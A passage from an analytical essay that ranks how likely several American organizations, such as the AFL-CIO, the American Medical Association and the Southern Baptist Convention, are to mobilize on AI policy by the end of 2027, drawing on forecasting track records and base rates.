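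The system could also miss a date that organizers had announced. It forecast nationwide protests in Mexico on December 1, 2014, but not their size or which cities would take part. Protesters had chosen the anniversary of the president's inauguration and put the date in a hashtag that the software couldn't read. Anniversaries are easy to overlook but take little effort to check, as Leo XIV's choice of date for his encyclical also suggests.

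### Forecasts about AI politics

Forecasting tournaments have asked a few questions about AI politics, mostly about opinion and laws. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzed a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Their median forecasts of AI test scores were close on most of the five benchmarks, but they overestimated public concern. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to call computers or technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6%.

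Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, had an estimate of 1.15% for the same question (*What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*), which was also too high. Its forecast for January 2028, in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, is 11.7%, down from 19.3% in an older copy of the question. Even 11.7% would be almost 20 times the 2025 result.

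People who follow AI closely apparently tend to overestimate how soon everyone else will care about it. Forecasters of church or union politics who read about AI every day should expect the same bias in themselves and lower most of their probabilities.

The tournament evidence on legislation is thinner. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus forecast of a 1% chance that the United States would enact a substantive AI law before 2026, but only 26 days remained, so the forecast required little skill. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* reports a workshop of about 20 participants, with only five or six forecasting each question. None of these forecasts were about whether a named church, union or medical society would commit money.

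Shifts in general polls could raise the base rate for every organization, but they don't help identify which one will mobilize. In Gallup (2026), 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* described a survey in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other in a year. Muthiah and colleagues also point out that answering a poll requires almost nothing of people, while organizing a protest shows that they will give something up.

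### Why churches and unions are harder to forecast

Goldstone's team had 117 usable crises, and EMBERS had hundreds of protests a month. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), a test of language models as conflict forecasters, drew 310 main test cases from only five countries. By contrast, at least nine American organizations appear to have reached level 3 or 4 on AI between 2023 and 2026: the Teamsters, the Writers Guild, the actors' union, the Authors Guild, the California Medical Association, the American Psychological Association, the National Association of Evangelicals, the Catholic bishops and the electricians' union.

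Mobilization is also harder to observe than wars and large protests, which newspapers report and several projects compile into daily or monthly records. No comparable project records when a denomination considers hiring a lobbyist and decides against it, and lobbying registers mostly miss churches and the armed forces. There is also no agreed list of churches and associations to track, whereas the list of countries is short and well known.

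Someone could start such a record now, but with 100 organizations and a 5% annual base rate, it would take about 23 years to match Goldstone's 117 cases. AI policy will probably have changed greatly by then.

### Which organizations look likeliest to move next

If about 60 American organizations could have made the kind of move those nine made, the base rate was about 4% a year. The 60 is a guess, but 5% is a reasonable starting point. The ranking below covers six organizations that have not clearly reached level 3 themselves and estimates how likely each is to move by December 31, 2027. An organization counts as having moved if it publicly assigns staff or money, or sends people to lobby, for or against a named AI measure. The percentages are judgments, since no one has measured the hit rate of any of the eight signs.

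| Rank | Organization and issue | Chance | Signs in December 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AFL-CIO, on AI at work | 65% | A resolution that promises a campaign, staff who write policy proposals, harm to members | No published budget |
| 2 | American Medical Association, on software that replaces doctors | 50% | A firmer policy, letters to Congress, a model bill, a state pilot program | Many doctors like AI tools |
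| 3 | Southern Baptist Convention, on chatbots and children | 20% | Catholic bishops have acted, and delegates meet in June | Ties to a president who resists AI rules |
| 4 | Office and Professional Employees International Union, on data centers | 10% | Its president has argued publicly for limits | Other unions want the work |
| 5 | A large national veterans' organization, on autonomous weapons | 5% | Retired officers have filed briefs as individuals | Members disagree, and no bill forces a choice |
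| 6 | International Mathematical Union, on AI companies | 2% | It has endorsed a declaration | Its assembly next meets in 2030 |

The AFL-CIO comes first because it is closest to mobilizing on AI policy. Its Tech Institute is already producing proposals with the Economic Policy Institute, and its affiliates agree on workplace rules even though they disagree on data centers. Mills Rodrigo also reported on December 7 that employers have begun to cite AI when they cut labor costs. But Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, described unions in September as still working out their positions. Lobbying for the PRO Act, the bill to make bargaining easier, would not count because the bill is not about AI.

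The American Medical Association has lobbyists, and AI medical services concern the core of its members' work. It would be more likely to mobilize if state legislatures took up the model bill on these services early in 2027, because it would then have an opponent and a deadline.

The Catholic bishops are missing from the table because they have already reached level 3. Oscar Cantú, who chairs their AI task force, has warned that time is running out to establish human oversight (Christian 2026, *Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop*). The bishops could still go further by joining a lawsuit or giving parishes a bill to campaign on. The European bishops' October declaration makes that slightly more likely, but both groups were responding to an encyclical published five months before ICN reported the declaration, so it is hardly an independent sign.

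The Southern Baptists get 20%, the figure the scoring example gives for one good sign. They have a policy office that could start quickly, but their 2026 meeting passed no resolution on AI policy.

Pressure from union members could change the fourth row. Arria reported in August that some union leaders who embrace AI were facing objections from their members. If a union that now works with AI companies elected a critic as its leader, it would belong near the top of the table.

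The table has no row for serving officers because the law bars them from mobilizing. A veterans' organization is the closest group that could act for them, and a congressional hearing on the talks between Trump and Xi might prompt one to do so.

### What would prove the ranking wrong

The ranking would fail most clearly if one of the bottom three organizations mobilized while the AFL-CIO and the American Medical Association did not. That would suggest that public anger, or a single leader, matters more than staff and agreement among members.

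The percentages could be wrong even if the ranking is right. They imply that one or two of the six constituencies will mobilize. If none do, a flat forecast of 5% for each would score better, but that wouldn't prove the percentages wrong, because they imply about a 12% chance of that outcome. If only one of the top two mobilizes, the percentages would score better than the flat 5%. If four mobilize, the percentages were much too low.

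The six are not independent, because a new bill in Congress to bar state AI laws could push the unions, doctors and Baptists to act in the same month. Several moves with a shared cause would therefore be weaker evidence against the ranking than several with separate causes.

Some results would count against the reasoning even if the ranking scored well. If the AFL-CIO endorsed a halt to data center construction over the building trades' objections, division among members would be a smaller obstacle than the entry rule implies. If the Southern Baptists started a campaign in January without a bill, meeting or outside organizer to prompt it, none of the signs in the table would have predicted it.
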